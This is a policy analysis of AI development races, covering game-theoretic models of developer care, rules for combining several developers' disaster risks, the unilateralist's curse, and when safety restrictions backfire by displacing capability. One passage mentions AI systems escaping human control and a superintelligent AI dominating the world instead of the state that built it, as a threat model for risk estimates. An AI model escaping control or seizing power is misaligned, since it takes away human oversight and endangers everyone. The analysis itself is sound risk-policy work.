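Taking precautions slows a developer down, and sometimes the added safety isn't worth the delay. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who meet in pairs to race over W rounds. A developer that ignores precautions is s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more.

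Suppose first that the race is short, so the final prize B matters far more than profits along the way. Two careful developers each earn B/(2W) per round. Two reckless ones finish sooner and each earn (1 − p)sB/(2W). Care is better for both if (1 − p)s is less than 1, or in other words if

p > 1 − 1/s.

But a reckless developer beats a careful one and takes the whole prize. Against an opponent equally likely to be either kind, a careful developer gets half the prize half the time and otherwise nothing. A reckless one gets the whole prize or half of it, which is three times as much on average before allowing for speed and setbacks. Care therefore spreads only if

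p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If recklessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful even without safety rules, so the rules change little. Between 33% and 78%, they are reckless even though they would all gain from being careful, so rules help. Below 33%, rules leave the developers worse off.

If the same comparison is extended to five developers, with equal weight on every possible number of reckless rivals, the upper threshold rises from 78% to about 94%. A careful developer wins only if all its rivals are careful too, which is less likely when there are more of them. Adding developers therefore widens the range of risks in which rules are needed.

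In a long race, profits in each round matter more than the distant prize, and developers can be too careful. Suppose a reckless developer has a 50% chance of being caught in each round and earns nothing in the rounds when it is caught. With the paper's other values, careful behavior then spreads at any level of risk, even though developers would all earn more if they were all reckless when the risk is below 33%. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

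This advice is reasonable for failures that a company can recover from. A firm might sensibly accept a 30% chance of losing a product in return for speed, but nobody should accept the same chance of a catastrophe on behalf of the public. The advice is a poor guide to catastrophes because the model measures welfare by developers' earnings. Its results also hold if a setback hits every developer in the race, but it still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

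Risk also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the same developers in simulated networks. When a few developers had many competitors and most had only a few, recklessness became rarer under almost all conditions, which reduced the need for rules. Almost nothing changed on a grid where every developer had the same number of neighbours. Counting developers may therefore be misleading if a handful of them influence all the rest.

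### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms slower to release products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with a product that may be unsafe. A firm can release its product now, or test it privately and decide later. Tests miss some unsafe products, while release reveals whether a product is safe, and a firm can withdraw one that proves harmful. The first firm to release keeps a larger share of the market. But the two products use similar technology and tend to share flaws, so a firm that waits can learn from the other's experience.

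The table below uses their formulas to show each firm's expected profit in two cases where the products share every flaw and tests catch 80% of unsafe products. A product sold alone earns 1 in each of two periods if it is safe, and costs its firm 1 if it isn't.

| | 59% chance of being unsafe; first mover keeps 60% of the market | 62% chance of being unsafe; first mover keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 0.115 | 0.070 |
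| Both wait | 0.099 | 0.078 |
| Firm releases while its rival waits | 0.066 | 0.102 |
| Firm waits while its rival releases | 0.164 | 0.038 |

When the first mover keeps 60%, the firms would earn most together by both releasing, but neither does, because each does better by waiting whatever the other does. When the first mover keeps 90%, they would earn most together by both waiting, but both rush because each does better by releasing. The chances of an unsafe product are so high only because the example sets the cost of an unsafe product equal to one period's profit. If that cost were 100 times as high, the same two patterns would appear when the chances were about 1.4% and 1.6%.

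A delay that is too long for the firms may still be good for the public, because a firm bears only part of the harm it causes. Choi and colleagues find that if the harm to society is large, it is usually best for neither firm to release at first. Moreover, a firm can learn from a rival's mistakes only if it survives them. The model therefore fits faulty products much better than it fits the loss of control in Gan's takeoff period, when one lab's failure destroys what every lab has at stake.

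### Which results depend on the model

The most consistent finding is that a race becomes more dangerous when a small lead is worth more. In Gan's three-lab race, doubling κ raises the risk from 75% to 81%, and halving it lowers the risk to 49%. In Polborn's two-developer example, raising α from 3 to 30 raises the risk from 7% to 42%. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a larger first-mover advantage makes developers rush instead of wait, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that giving small leads more weight raises the risk under most conditions. Because these models measure the value of a lead in different ways, their agreement supports the finding fairly strongly, though they all assume that care slows a developer down.

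The effect of adding a developer is much less settled.

| Model | Effect of adding a developer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 model, with capabilities unknown | Less care and more risk | A team's own danger matters only if it wins |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More speed and more risk | Firms shift a fixed pool of resources away from safety |
| Gan, with total hazard fixed | Faster labs and more risk | Each lab counts a smaller share of the hazard |
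| Gan, with hazard fixed per lab | More risk, though labs slow slightly after the third | Each lab adds a dangerous system |
| Han and colleagues, short race | Recklessness spreads over a wider range of risks | One reckless rival is enough to beat a careful developer |
| Polborn | More care and less risk, if v is no greater than 1 | Nobody can rely on others' care, and a small advantage wins less often |

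The effect of resources is just as sensitive, since it reverses at a market size that nobody can currently identify. A restriction that drives one developer out of the race may therefore make the remaining developers more or less careful. The outcome depends largely on whether the danger comes from the winner alone, from every system in use, or from the worst of those systems.

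## How many developers' carelessness adds up to one risk

Suppose three developers are building AI. The chance of a disaster is 2% at the first, 5% at the second and 20% at the third, and they hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the industry's capability. The industry's overall risk could be below 5% or above 25%, depending on how a disaster would come about. Moving capability from the first developer to the third could raise that risk considerably or not change it at all.

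Four simple rules cover most of the possibilities. In the formulas, r is a developer's disaster risk, which is one minus its safety level.

Under the weakest-link rule, total risk equals the risk posed by the least careful developer able to cause the harm:

R = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

For the three developers, this is 20%.

Under the any-failure rule, disaster occurs if any one developer fails. If their failures are independent, the chance that nobody fails is the product of all the safety levels, so

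R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ).

This comes to 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 25.5%.

The share-weighted rule takes an average of the developers' risks, weighted by their shares of capability or use, w:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Here it gives 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 4.7%.

Under the winner-only rule, only the care taken by the developer who finishes first matters. Until the race ends, the risk is

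R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ,

where p is a developer's chance of winning, which depends on the race itself. If that chance equals the developer's share of capability, the risk is again 4.7%. Once somebody has won, it becomes 2%, 5% or 20%.

| Rule | At the start | Ten points of share move from the first developer to the third | Third developer halves its risk | First developer halves its risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
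| Weakest-link | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Any-failure | 25.5% | 25.5% | 16.2% | 24.8% |
| Share-weighted | 4.7% | 6.5% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Winner-only | 4.7% | 6.5% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

The gap between 4.7% and 25.5% arises partly because the inputs mean different things under different rules. Under the weakest-link and any-failure rules, 20% is the chance that the third developer causes a disaster with the tenth of capability it has now. Under the share-weighted rule, it is the chance of a disaster if the third developer held all the capability. Anyone estimating these risks for real developers would have to decide which of the two to estimate.

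The any-failure figure also assumes that developers fail independently, which is doubtful because they copy each other's methods and probably share some flaws. If the third developer failed whenever another did, the total risk would be 20%, the same as under the weakest-link rule. If no two developers ever failed together, it would be 27%, the sum of the three risks. So correlation can't change the answer much in this example, although it would with fifty developers of similar carelessness.

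### Why careful developers may sink to the lowest standard

The weakest-link rule comes from the economics of public goods, things like flood protection that benefit people whether or not they paid for them. Jack Hirshleifer proposed it in 1983 with the story of a low-lying island called Anarchia, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast, and when the sea rises it comes in over the lowest one. In a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) writes this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the height of each person's dyke and X is the protection everybody gets.

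With two islanders, neither gains by building his wall higher than the other's. Each therefore matches his neighbour, up to the height at which more protection is no longer worth the cost to him. Hirshleifer expected both to end up at the height the less keen islander prefers. Higher walls would usually be better for the pair, but the less keen islander ignores the benefit to his neighbour.

Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on many people's work. In the model from Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a person who values a working system at v and pays c for each unit of effort x gets

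vP(x) − cx,

where P is the probability that the system works and x is the lowest effort anyone makes. If everybody else is sure to match, that person adds effort until vP′(x) = c, the point at which another unit costs as much as it is worth. Beyond the point where others stop matching, extra effort achieves nothing. The person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the reliability of the whole system.

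Varian leaves P general, but a simple choice for the three developers is P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, which means each unit of effort cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. A developer then stops adding effort when its risk falls to c/v. If the three value safety at 50, 20 and 5 times the cost of a unit of effort, they would choose risks of 2%, 5% and 20% when acting alone. But if total risk depends only on the least careful developer, the first two gain nothing from their extra care and let their own risks rise to 20% as well, which leaves total risk at 20%. Polborn's race model reaches a similar result, with every developer as reckless as the worst.

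If real developers differ in how careful they are, they probably have reasons for care that the strict rule leaves out. A developer may fear lawsuits, or losing customers after an accident that is clearly its fault. Some harms also come only from its own system.

Varian's formulas give the standard that would be best for the three developers together. If they value safety equally and differ only in the cost of care, that standard leaves a risk of 9%, the average of the risks they would choose separately. The third developer would be worse off at 9% than at 20%, but the other two would gain about three times as much as it lost, so they could pay it to be more careful. In this model, adding developers doesn't change the risk if they are all alike. A larger group is more dangerous because it is more likely to include a developer that finds care expensive.

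Liability law could enforce a standard, but the type of liability matters. Under strict liability, those responsible for a failure pay for it however careful they were. Varian finds that this doesn't generally work when the least careful developer determines the risk. Safety then depends on every developer taking care, and one that expects full compensation for any failure has little reason to take care. A negligence rule works better. The court sets a level of due care, and only developers that fall below it pay. If the others meet the standard, each developer does best by meeting it too. This assumes that a court can make the third developer pay, but national restrictions often don't reach that developer.

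The weakest-link rule gives people less reason to free-ride. When contributions add up, an islander can do nothing and enjoy his neighbour's work, but on Anarchia he would be flooded too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supported the prediction that people free-ride least under this rule. The players in its experiments moved in sequence, which helps because, in Varian's model, someone who goes first can choose a high effort knowing that the next person will match it. The players then avoid the worst outcomes, but they still don't go beyond what the least motivated player wants. In the three-developer example, a careful leader who went first could not get the third developer below 20%.

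### What people do when the lowest effort decides

People who choose at the same time do much worse. The best-known evidence comes from a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, in which seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds of a game. In each round, everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7 without discussing it, and then learned the lowest number that anyone had chosen. According to Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, each player's payoff in dollars was

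0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Everyone choosing the same number is a Nash equilibrium, whichever number it is, and 7 is the best one for everyone.

No group reached the outcome in which everyone chose 7. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) reports that no group's lowest choice was ever above 4 or stayed above 1 for more than three rounds. In two groups it was 1 in every round. Yet by Crawford's account, only 2% of players (about two of roughly a hundred) chose 1 in the first round, while 31% chose 7. The players who started higher lowered their choices because they saw or feared low effort from someone else.

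The size of the group seems to matter a great deal. When the same people played in pairs, with a new partner each round, their efforts showed little or no trend. The payoff rule also matters. In a later version, payoffs depended on the median effort in a group of nine, which one player's low effort has little effect on, and groups tended to stay at their first median.

These results apply only loosely to AI. The number of leading developers is closer to two than to fifteen, and they can watch each other more closely than the players could. But the players gained nothing by beating one another, while a developer that cuts corners may win customers or the whole race. The experiment is mainly useful for showing that standards can collapse even without rivalry. Developers who would all prefer to be careful might still stop being careful if they believed that one of them would be careless.

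Talking does not reliably solve the problem. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe an experiment by Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann in which groups of nine first announced what they intended to choose. In only one of eight groups did everyone choose 7 throughout. In their own experiment, with 210 students, an instruction to pick the highest number solved the problem in groups that stayed together, if the experimenter read it aloud so that everyone knew everyone had heard it. Groups that changed every round also needed a bonus payment. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, got large groups to cooperate by starting with small ones, usually pairs, and adding people slowly. Public safety pledges might therefore work among a few developers who deal with each other for years, and work less well if new ones keep arriving.

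### When the most optimistic developer decides

In Varian's model, a developer is careless because care takes more effort than it is worth to that developer. Carelessness can also come from an honest mistake. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can act alone and each wants only what is best for everyone. The action might be publishing a dangerous discovery or releasing the weights of a very capable AI model.

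Each member estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose that the action is in fact harmful, and that each member has a probability p of overestimating its value enough to go ahead. The chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)ᴺ for N members, so the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

This is the any-failure formula with equal risks. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one member deciding alone gets it wrong 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member acts is 40% with three members, about 50% with four, and 58% with five. Nobody in the model is selfish, and their estimates are right on average, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues mention the hydrogen bomb. Perhaps four governments knew its mechanism and kept it secret,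 until the staff of an American magazine worked it out and published it, believing this would do good.

In the model, a law that stopped one of four developers from releasing a harmful AI model would lower the chance of release from about 50% to 40%. This modest gain disappears if a fifth developer, judging independently, replaces the one the law removed. Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national laws moves the problem from developers to countries, because the country most favourable to the action is the one most likely to allow it. The same calculation applies when any one party can block an action. If a common rule needs the agreement of four countries, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the rule fails about half the time.

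Each member can compensate by asking how good the action would look if everyone else had decided against it, and requiring a higher estimate before acting. In a version where the true value is also random, the best threshold rises from 0.54 for two members to 1 for four. If four members used a threshold of 1, the chance that any of them took the harmful action above would fall from 50% to about 9%, but they would also pass up some good actions. A majority vote also works well, but it requires the losers to accept the result, which a developer determined to go ahead won't do.

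*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has mostly been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues lend this some support by conceding that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the successes may simply be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. The historical argument is also harder to apply to AI, because the record cannot contain an action that killed everybody and so is a poor guide to actions that might.

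### What moving capability does under each rule

In the table above, moving ten points of share from the first developer to the third raised the share-weighted figure from 4.7% to 6.5% but left the weakest-link figure at 20%. The weakest-link figure depends only on the riskiest developer's risk. The third developer was already the riskiest, and gaining share didn't change its risk. Under a strict weakest-link rule, displacement therefore matters only if it pushes a careless developer past a dangerous capability level or makes it more careless.

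Passing such a level could raise the risk sharply. Suppose that causing the harm takes at least 15% of the industry's present capability. With a 10% share, the third developer is too weak to cause it, and the weakest-link risk is the second developer's 5%. If the third developer's share grows to 20%, the weakest-link risk rises to 20%, and another ten points of share would not raise it further. Under the any-failure rule, the third developer's growth from 10% to 20% raises the risk from 6.9% to 25.5%.

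A small displacement of capability can do all the damage if it takes a follower past the dangerous level, and a large one can do none if the follower stays below it. A government that doesn't know where that level is can't easily tell which situation it is in. The level is also likely to be a fixed amount of capability rather than a share of the total, so a follower that keeps improving will probably reach it anyway. In that case displacement makes the follower reach it sooner, and the harm is the extra risk between that date and the date it would otherwise have done so.

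Displacement may also change how careful the third developer is. New customers could tempt it to grow faster than its safety team, and if its risk rose from 20% to 25%, the weakest-link total would too. But it could become more careful if the shift gave it a comfortable lead, as in the 2013 race model.

The any-failure figure stayed at 25.5% in the table only because each developer's risk was fixed. If hazard instead grows in proportion to capability, doubling the third developer's share has the same effect as exposing it to its original risk twice, so its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 0.80 to 0.80², or 0.64. The first developer's risk falls only from 2% to about 1.7%, and total risk rises from 25.5% to about 40%. The choice between treating risk as fixed for each developer and letting it grow with capability can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule.

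### Which rule fits which harm

Nobody has established which rule fits which harm from AI, so the matching has to rest on how each harm would probably happen.

Deliberate misuse is the best candidate for the weakest-link rule, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that is capable enough and will comply. Better filters on other models won't stop a person who can find that one. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could reproduce the attack demonstration from Fable 5. This fits the pattern, at least for an attack so easy that small models could manage it.

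But attackers don't always choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Some use the model they already have, some don't know which one has the weakest safeguards, and the most ambitious may need the most capable model whatever its safeguards. Hirshleifer describes rules between the extremes, which rank the contributions and put different weights on them. Suppose an attacker ends up with the third developer's model 70% of the time, the second's 20% and the first's 10%. The risk is then 15.2%. Most of it still comes from the third developer, but care at the other two also makes a difference. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) finds that softened rules of this kind have a single equilibrium, so the outcome doesn't depend on what developers expect from each other, whereas it did for the players in the 1990 experiment.

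Much misuse is less deliberate than this. People who commit ordinary fraud probably use whatever is popular and cheap. In that case the total harm depends on how many people use each model, which is closer to the share-weighted rule.

The any-failure rule fits loss of control better. If several developers have systems capable of escaping human control, one escape may be enough to cause disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an AI far more capable than people could dominate the world in place of the state that built it. The care taken by every other developer would then have made no difference. Under this rule, even restricting the most careful developer lowers the risk slightly if nobody replaces it. Removing the first developer altogether lowers it from 25.5% to 24%.

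The any-failure rule is harder to justify if one developer's failure would not always be catastrophic. Other developers might have safe systems that help contain the one that escaped, in which case the rule would count some recoverable failures as disasters. The rule would also overstate the danger if only one or two developers could build a system that would be dangerous if it escaped.

The share-weighted rule makes most sense for accidents that scale with use, such as programming agents deleting files or systems giving bad medical advice. A model that handles a tenth of the work will have roughly a tenth of the opportunities to go wrong. For these accidents, the relevant share is a developer's share of use, which can be very different from its share of capability. A weighted average also leaves out total use. If a restriction shrinks the whole industry, there may be fewer accidents even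 though the average system is less careful. The break-even displacement therefore depends on how much capability disappears as well as how much moves.

The winner-only rule applies only if finishing first gives a developer enough power to prevent the rest from doing harm. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers expect that the first state or group to reach superintelligence will be able to take over the world. They also cite analysts who think espionage would soon wipe out any advantage, in which case the losers' carelessness would matter too. The rule also leaves out everything that happens before the race ends, including the present mistakes of a developer that will never win but may already have millions of users.

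### Defences and shared safety methods

All four formulas take the harm from each developer as given, but the people at risk can sometimes protect themselves. Brooks makes this objection to the story of Anarchia. An islander who distrusts his neighbour can build a dyke around all of his own land. If two people each own half of a square island, the cautious one has to build 50% more dyke to cover the border between them, but he stays dry however low his neighbour's dyke is, so his protection no longer equals the lowest contribution.

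A bank that repairs the flaws in its software is likewise safer from attack, whichever model the attacker uses. If such defences blocked half of the disasters from every source, the weakest-link risk in the three-developer example would fall from 20% to 10%, the any-failure risk from 25.5% to 13.1% and the share-weighted risk from 4.7% to 2.4%. No restriction on the first developer could lower the weakest-link risk to 10%.

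Separate defences can be wasteful. On Brooks's island, the two owners build five lengths of wall in total if they act alone, but a shared sea wall needs only four. People who can't pay for a wall also stay exposed. A defence against stolen passwords is much easier to picture than one against a system that is better than its opponents at finding ways around defences, so this option probably helps more against misuse than against loss of control.

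Careful developers can also try to make the careless one safer by publishing their safety methods. They are likely to publish too little because, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a company pays the full cost of safety work while much of the benefit goes to others. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that safety research and capability research are hard to separate, so sharing safety research may also spread capability. Suppose the first developer's publications halved the third developer's risk to 10%, but also made it capable enough to cause the harm for the first time. The weakest-link risk would then rise from 5% to 10%.

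## When a restriction does more harm than good

*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay on AI policy, says that a pause on large AI training runs that bound only Western developers would have "more ambiguous" effects on catastrophic risk than a worldwide pause, partly because it would drive AI development into laxer jurisdictions. The condition below for when such a restriction does more harm than good comes from arithmetic done for this report, not from a published result about AI, and its numbers are invented.

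### The break-even condition

Take a restriction that removes R units of capability from careful developers, where each unit has a hazard of h. On its own, the removal lowers total hazard by Rh. But a fraction d of the capability, the displacement fraction, reappears at unrestricted developers. That is dR units, and each has a hazard of kh, where k is the safety differential. Together they add dRkh, so the net change in hazard is

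dRkh − Rh = Rh(kd − 1).

R and h are both positive, so the restriction raises total hazard when kd is more than 1, or in other words when

d > 1/k.

The break-even displacement is therefore one divided by the safety differential. The last three columns of the table show the change in hazard as a percentage of what the careful developers gave up.

| Safety differential (k) | Break-even displacement | Change if 10% reappears | Change if 30% reappears | Change if 60% reappears |
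|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −80% | −40% | +20% |
| 4 | 25% | −60% | +20% | +140% |
| 10 | 10% | 0% | +200% | +500% |

Neither R nor h appears in the condition, so a large restriction has the same break-even point as a small one. R and h affect only the size of the benefit or harm. At best, a restriction of this kind removes all of the hazard it targets, but with k at 10 and 60% displacement, it adds back six times what it removed. The same break-even point applies to the chance of disaster, because a higher cumulative hazard always means a higher chance of disaster.

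If the two groups of developers are equally careful, k is 1 and the restriction can raise the hazard only if more capability reappears than it removed. If the restriction falls on the less careful group, k is below 1 and even complete displacement lowers the hazard. So the displacement argument only counts against restrictions that leave less careful developers unrestricted.

An overall displacement figure can also mislead, because the most dangerous users may be more likely than others to switch supplier. If 1% of users cause all of the hazard, and 60% of them switch when only 20% of other users do, the overall displacement fraction is 20.4%. With k at 2, the restriction raises the hazard by 20%, even though the overall fraction is well below the 50% threshold, because 60% of the dangerous use has moved. This pattern is plausible, since people who intend serious harm have more reason than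 most to look for a substitute.

How much more dangerous a user becomes by switching models may also vary between users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of downloadable AI, shows that safeguards can deter opportunistic misuse even if experts can remove them. An expert who moves to an open-weight model might therefore become much more dangerous, but an amateur only slightly more.

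### Rules that also make the remaining work safer

So far the restriction only takes capability away, but many safety rules aim mainly to change how developers handle the capability they keep. If the restricted developers start with X units, and the rule makes each unit they keep a fraction g less hazardous, it removes another g(X − R)h of hazard. The break-even displacement becomes

d = (1 + g(X − R)/R)/k.

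In *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, Ritz (2009) derived an equivalent formula for firms that respond to a carbon price by both producing less and producing more cleanly.

If k is 4 and careful developers start with 400 units of capability, a restriction that removes 100 units and makes the remaining 300 units 10% less hazardous raises the threshold from 25% to 32.5%. A testing rule that achieves the same 10% improvement but removes only 20 units raises it to 72.5%. The safety improvement per unit of lost capability can therefore matter as much as the safety differential. A ban on access does badly by this measure because it makes nothing safer unless the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards.

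Rules can also backfire without shifting capability to less careful developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two bargain in advance over how to divide the revenue. A weak safety requirement that applies only to the specialist can reduce safety, probably because the first company leaves more of the safety work to the second. Appropriate standards for both companies can make the AI safer and more capable than it would be without rules, since each company can count on the other's effort.

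In the formula, a backfire like this makes g negative. If a rule removes 20 units but makes the other 380 units 5% more hazardous, it adds back 19 units' worth of hazard, for a net reduction of only 1. Almost any displacement would then make the rule do more harm than good.

### When careful capability prevents harm

Capability can lower risk as well as raise it, for instance when a bank uses a careful developer's model to find flaws in its software. Let b be the hazard from other sources that each unit of capability prevents, with the subscript c for careful developers and u for unrestricted ones. Removing R units now lowers total hazard by only R(h_c − b_c), and the displaced units add dR(h_u − b_u). If each kind of capability does more harm than good on balance, the break-even displacement is

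d = (h_c − b_c)/(h_u − b_u).

With hazards of 1 and 4 and no protective benefits, the threshold is 25%. With benefits of 0.4 from careful capability and 0.2 from unrestricted capability, it falls to 0.6/3.8, or about 16%. The benefit from careful capability alone would lower it to 15%, but the smaller benefit from unrestricted capability raises it slightly.

If a careful developer's capability prevents more harm than it causes, restricting it raises the risk even if no rival replaces any of it. Someone who believes this about a developer doesn't need the displacement argument to oppose the restriction. The developer will be tempted to believe it too, so its own estimate of b_c deserves some suspicion.

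A restriction takes more capability from the side that is slower to find substitutes. In one example from *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, releasing a model adds 0.82 units of capability to attackers over the period and 0.22 units to defenders, because defenders would have found substitutes faster. Withholding the model therefore deprives attackers of about 3.7 times as much capability as it does defenders. If attackers found substitutes faster, most of the loss would fall on defenders. Even the first ratio isn't enough to show that withholding does more good than harm, because a unit of capability may be worth much more to one side than to the other.

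### When displaced capability arrives late

Unrestricted developers may need time to build what the careful ones gave up, and society can use that time to prepare. If defences reduce the hazard of displaced capability to a fraction q of what it would have been, the restriction does harm only when

d > 1/(kq).

For instance, if displaced capability arrives a year late and defences halve its hazard in the meantime, a differential of 4 is effectively 2, and the threshold rises from 25% to 50%.

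A year is probably a generous assumption for models that already have close rivals. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and said the gap had shrunk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of pauses in AI development, assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause. After both sides had kept to the pause for two years, catching up would take less than six months. An estimate of the delay that looks safe when a restriction begins may therefore be too long later.

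Time is also useful only if defenders work faster than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives an example in which defenders deploy a protection once every two years on average, while attackers find a substitute four times a year. The defenders have only about an 11% chance of deploying a protection within one year and before the attackers find a substitute. At those odds, q would stay close to 1 and the threshold would barely change.

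Displaced capability may also stay with the new suppliers after the restriction ends. Suppose a restriction lasts one year and the displaced users stay with their new suppliers for two more. In the first year, the change in hazard is proportional to kd − 1, as before. In each later year, every displaced unit has a hazard of k instead of 1, which adds d(k − 1). The three-year total is d(3k − 2) − 1, so the break-even displacement is 1/(3k − 2). When k is 4, the break-even displacement falls from 25% to 10%.

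| Variant | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic condition | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Restriction removes 100 of 400 units and makes the rest 10% safer | 65% | 32.5% | 13% |
| Careful capability has a benefit of 0.4 and displaced capability 0.2 | 33% | 16% | 6% |
| Defences halve the hazard of displaced capability | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Displaced capability stays away for two more years | 25% | 10% | 4% |

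When k is 4, the threshold ranges from 10% to 50% under different assumptions that all seem plausible. A government that knew exactly how much safety differed between developers could still misjudge whether a restriction would do more harm than good if it ignored how long the displacement would last.

### When nobody knows the numbers

Real governments have to guess both d and k. A government that wants to minimise expected hazard needs the expected value of the product kd, and multiplying its best guess for k by its best guess for d can give the wrong sign.

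Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, 10% of the capability reappears at developers who are half as careful, so d is 0.1, k is 2 and the product is 0.2. In the other, d is 0.4, k is 5 and the product is 2. The average product is 1.1, so the restriction does slightly more harm than good in expectation. But multiplying the average d (0.25) by the average k (3.5) gives 0.875, which would wrongly suggest that the restriction helps.

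The gap of 0.225 is the covariance of d and k, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

E[kd] = E[k]E[d] + Cov(k, d).

Pairing 0.1 with 5 and 0.4 with 2 would give the same averages but an expected product of only 0.65. The expected product therefore depends on whether displacement tends to be high where carelessness is high.

Carelessness could attract business or drive it away. A country with no safety rules could attract more companies for that reason. But businesses may avoid a supplier whose products keep failing, so the most careless developers might attract the fewest customers. Ordinary customers seem more likely to avoid careless developers than people who want help with something harmful are, so the attraction of lax rules probably matters more for catastrophic risk.

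A restriction has a better expected result if the government can reverse it. In the first pair of cases, the restriction is equally likely to remove 80% of the hazard it targets or to double it. If the government could recognise the bad case immediately and repeal the rule, the expected result would be a 40% reduction in the hazard instead of a 10% increase. In practice, the government would take months to notice, and some of the displaced capability would not come back. But a restriction with good monitoring and an expiry date is still better than a permanent one with the same expected kd.

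### The condition under the other rules

The basic condition assumes that hazards add up, which they do under the any-failure rule if each developer's hazard grows in proportion to its capability. The differential can then be far larger than the ratio of the developers' disaster risks. In the earlier example, three developers had disaster risks of 2%, 5% and 20%, with 60%, 30% and 10% of the industry's capability. The third developer is about 66 times as hazardous as the first per unit of capability. Its disaster risk is only ten times as high, largely because it has a sixth as much capability. If capability moved from the first developer to the third, the break-even displacement would be about 1.5%. If it moved to the second instead, the differential would be about 5 and the break-even displacement about 20%.

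For accidents that depend on how much people use each system, the same three percentages can be read as accident rates per unit of use. The differential between the first and third developers is then 10, and the break-even displacement is 10%. This break-even is based on the number of accidents, not the average accident rate. If the first developer's use fell by 20 units and nobody replaced it, there would be fewer accidents, but the average rate would rise from 4.7% to 5.4%.

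Under the weakest-link rule, suppose a careless developer is ten units short of the capability it needs to cause the harm. If a restriction removes 50 units from careful developers, the careless one reaches that level when 20% of those units shift to it. In general, if a restriction removes R units, a developer that is G units short needs at least G/R of them to reach the level. This fraction falls as the restriction grows. It is 10% for a restriction of 100 units, and a restriction of fewer than ten units can't close the gap even if every unit shifts.

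The risk also depends on how widely the displaced capability spreads. If the 50 units were divided evenly among five careless developers, each ten units short of the threshold, none would cross it unless all 50 were displaced. Under this rule, a shift to one strong follower is therefore more dangerous than a larger shift spread over many weak ones.

Under this rule, restricting a careful developer is most useful when it is the only one with a dangerous system. Suppose that developer's risk is 5% and a restriction takes its system below the dangerous level. The risk falls to zero unless the careless developer crosses that level, in which case it becomes 20%. The restriction breaks even when the chance of crossing is 25%, because 25% of 20% is 5%. This threshold is again one divided by the differential, but it now limits the probability of a single event instead of the share of capability that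 moves.

The winner-only rule works differently because somebody always wins, so a restriction can't lower the risk just by removing capability. It has to buy enough extra care to make up for any loss in the careful developer's chance of winning. If a careful developer has a 70% chance of winning and a 10% risk of disaster, and its rival has a 30% chance of winning and a 40% risk, the total risk is

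0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%.

Now let a rule halve the careful developer's risk to 5%. If its chance of winning drops to 60%, the total is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40%, which is 19% again. The rule therefore breaks even at a loss of ten percentage points. The general formula for the largest tolerable loss is

p(r − r′)/(s − r′),

where p is the careful developer's original chance of winning, r and r′ are its risk before and after the rule, and s is its rival's risk.

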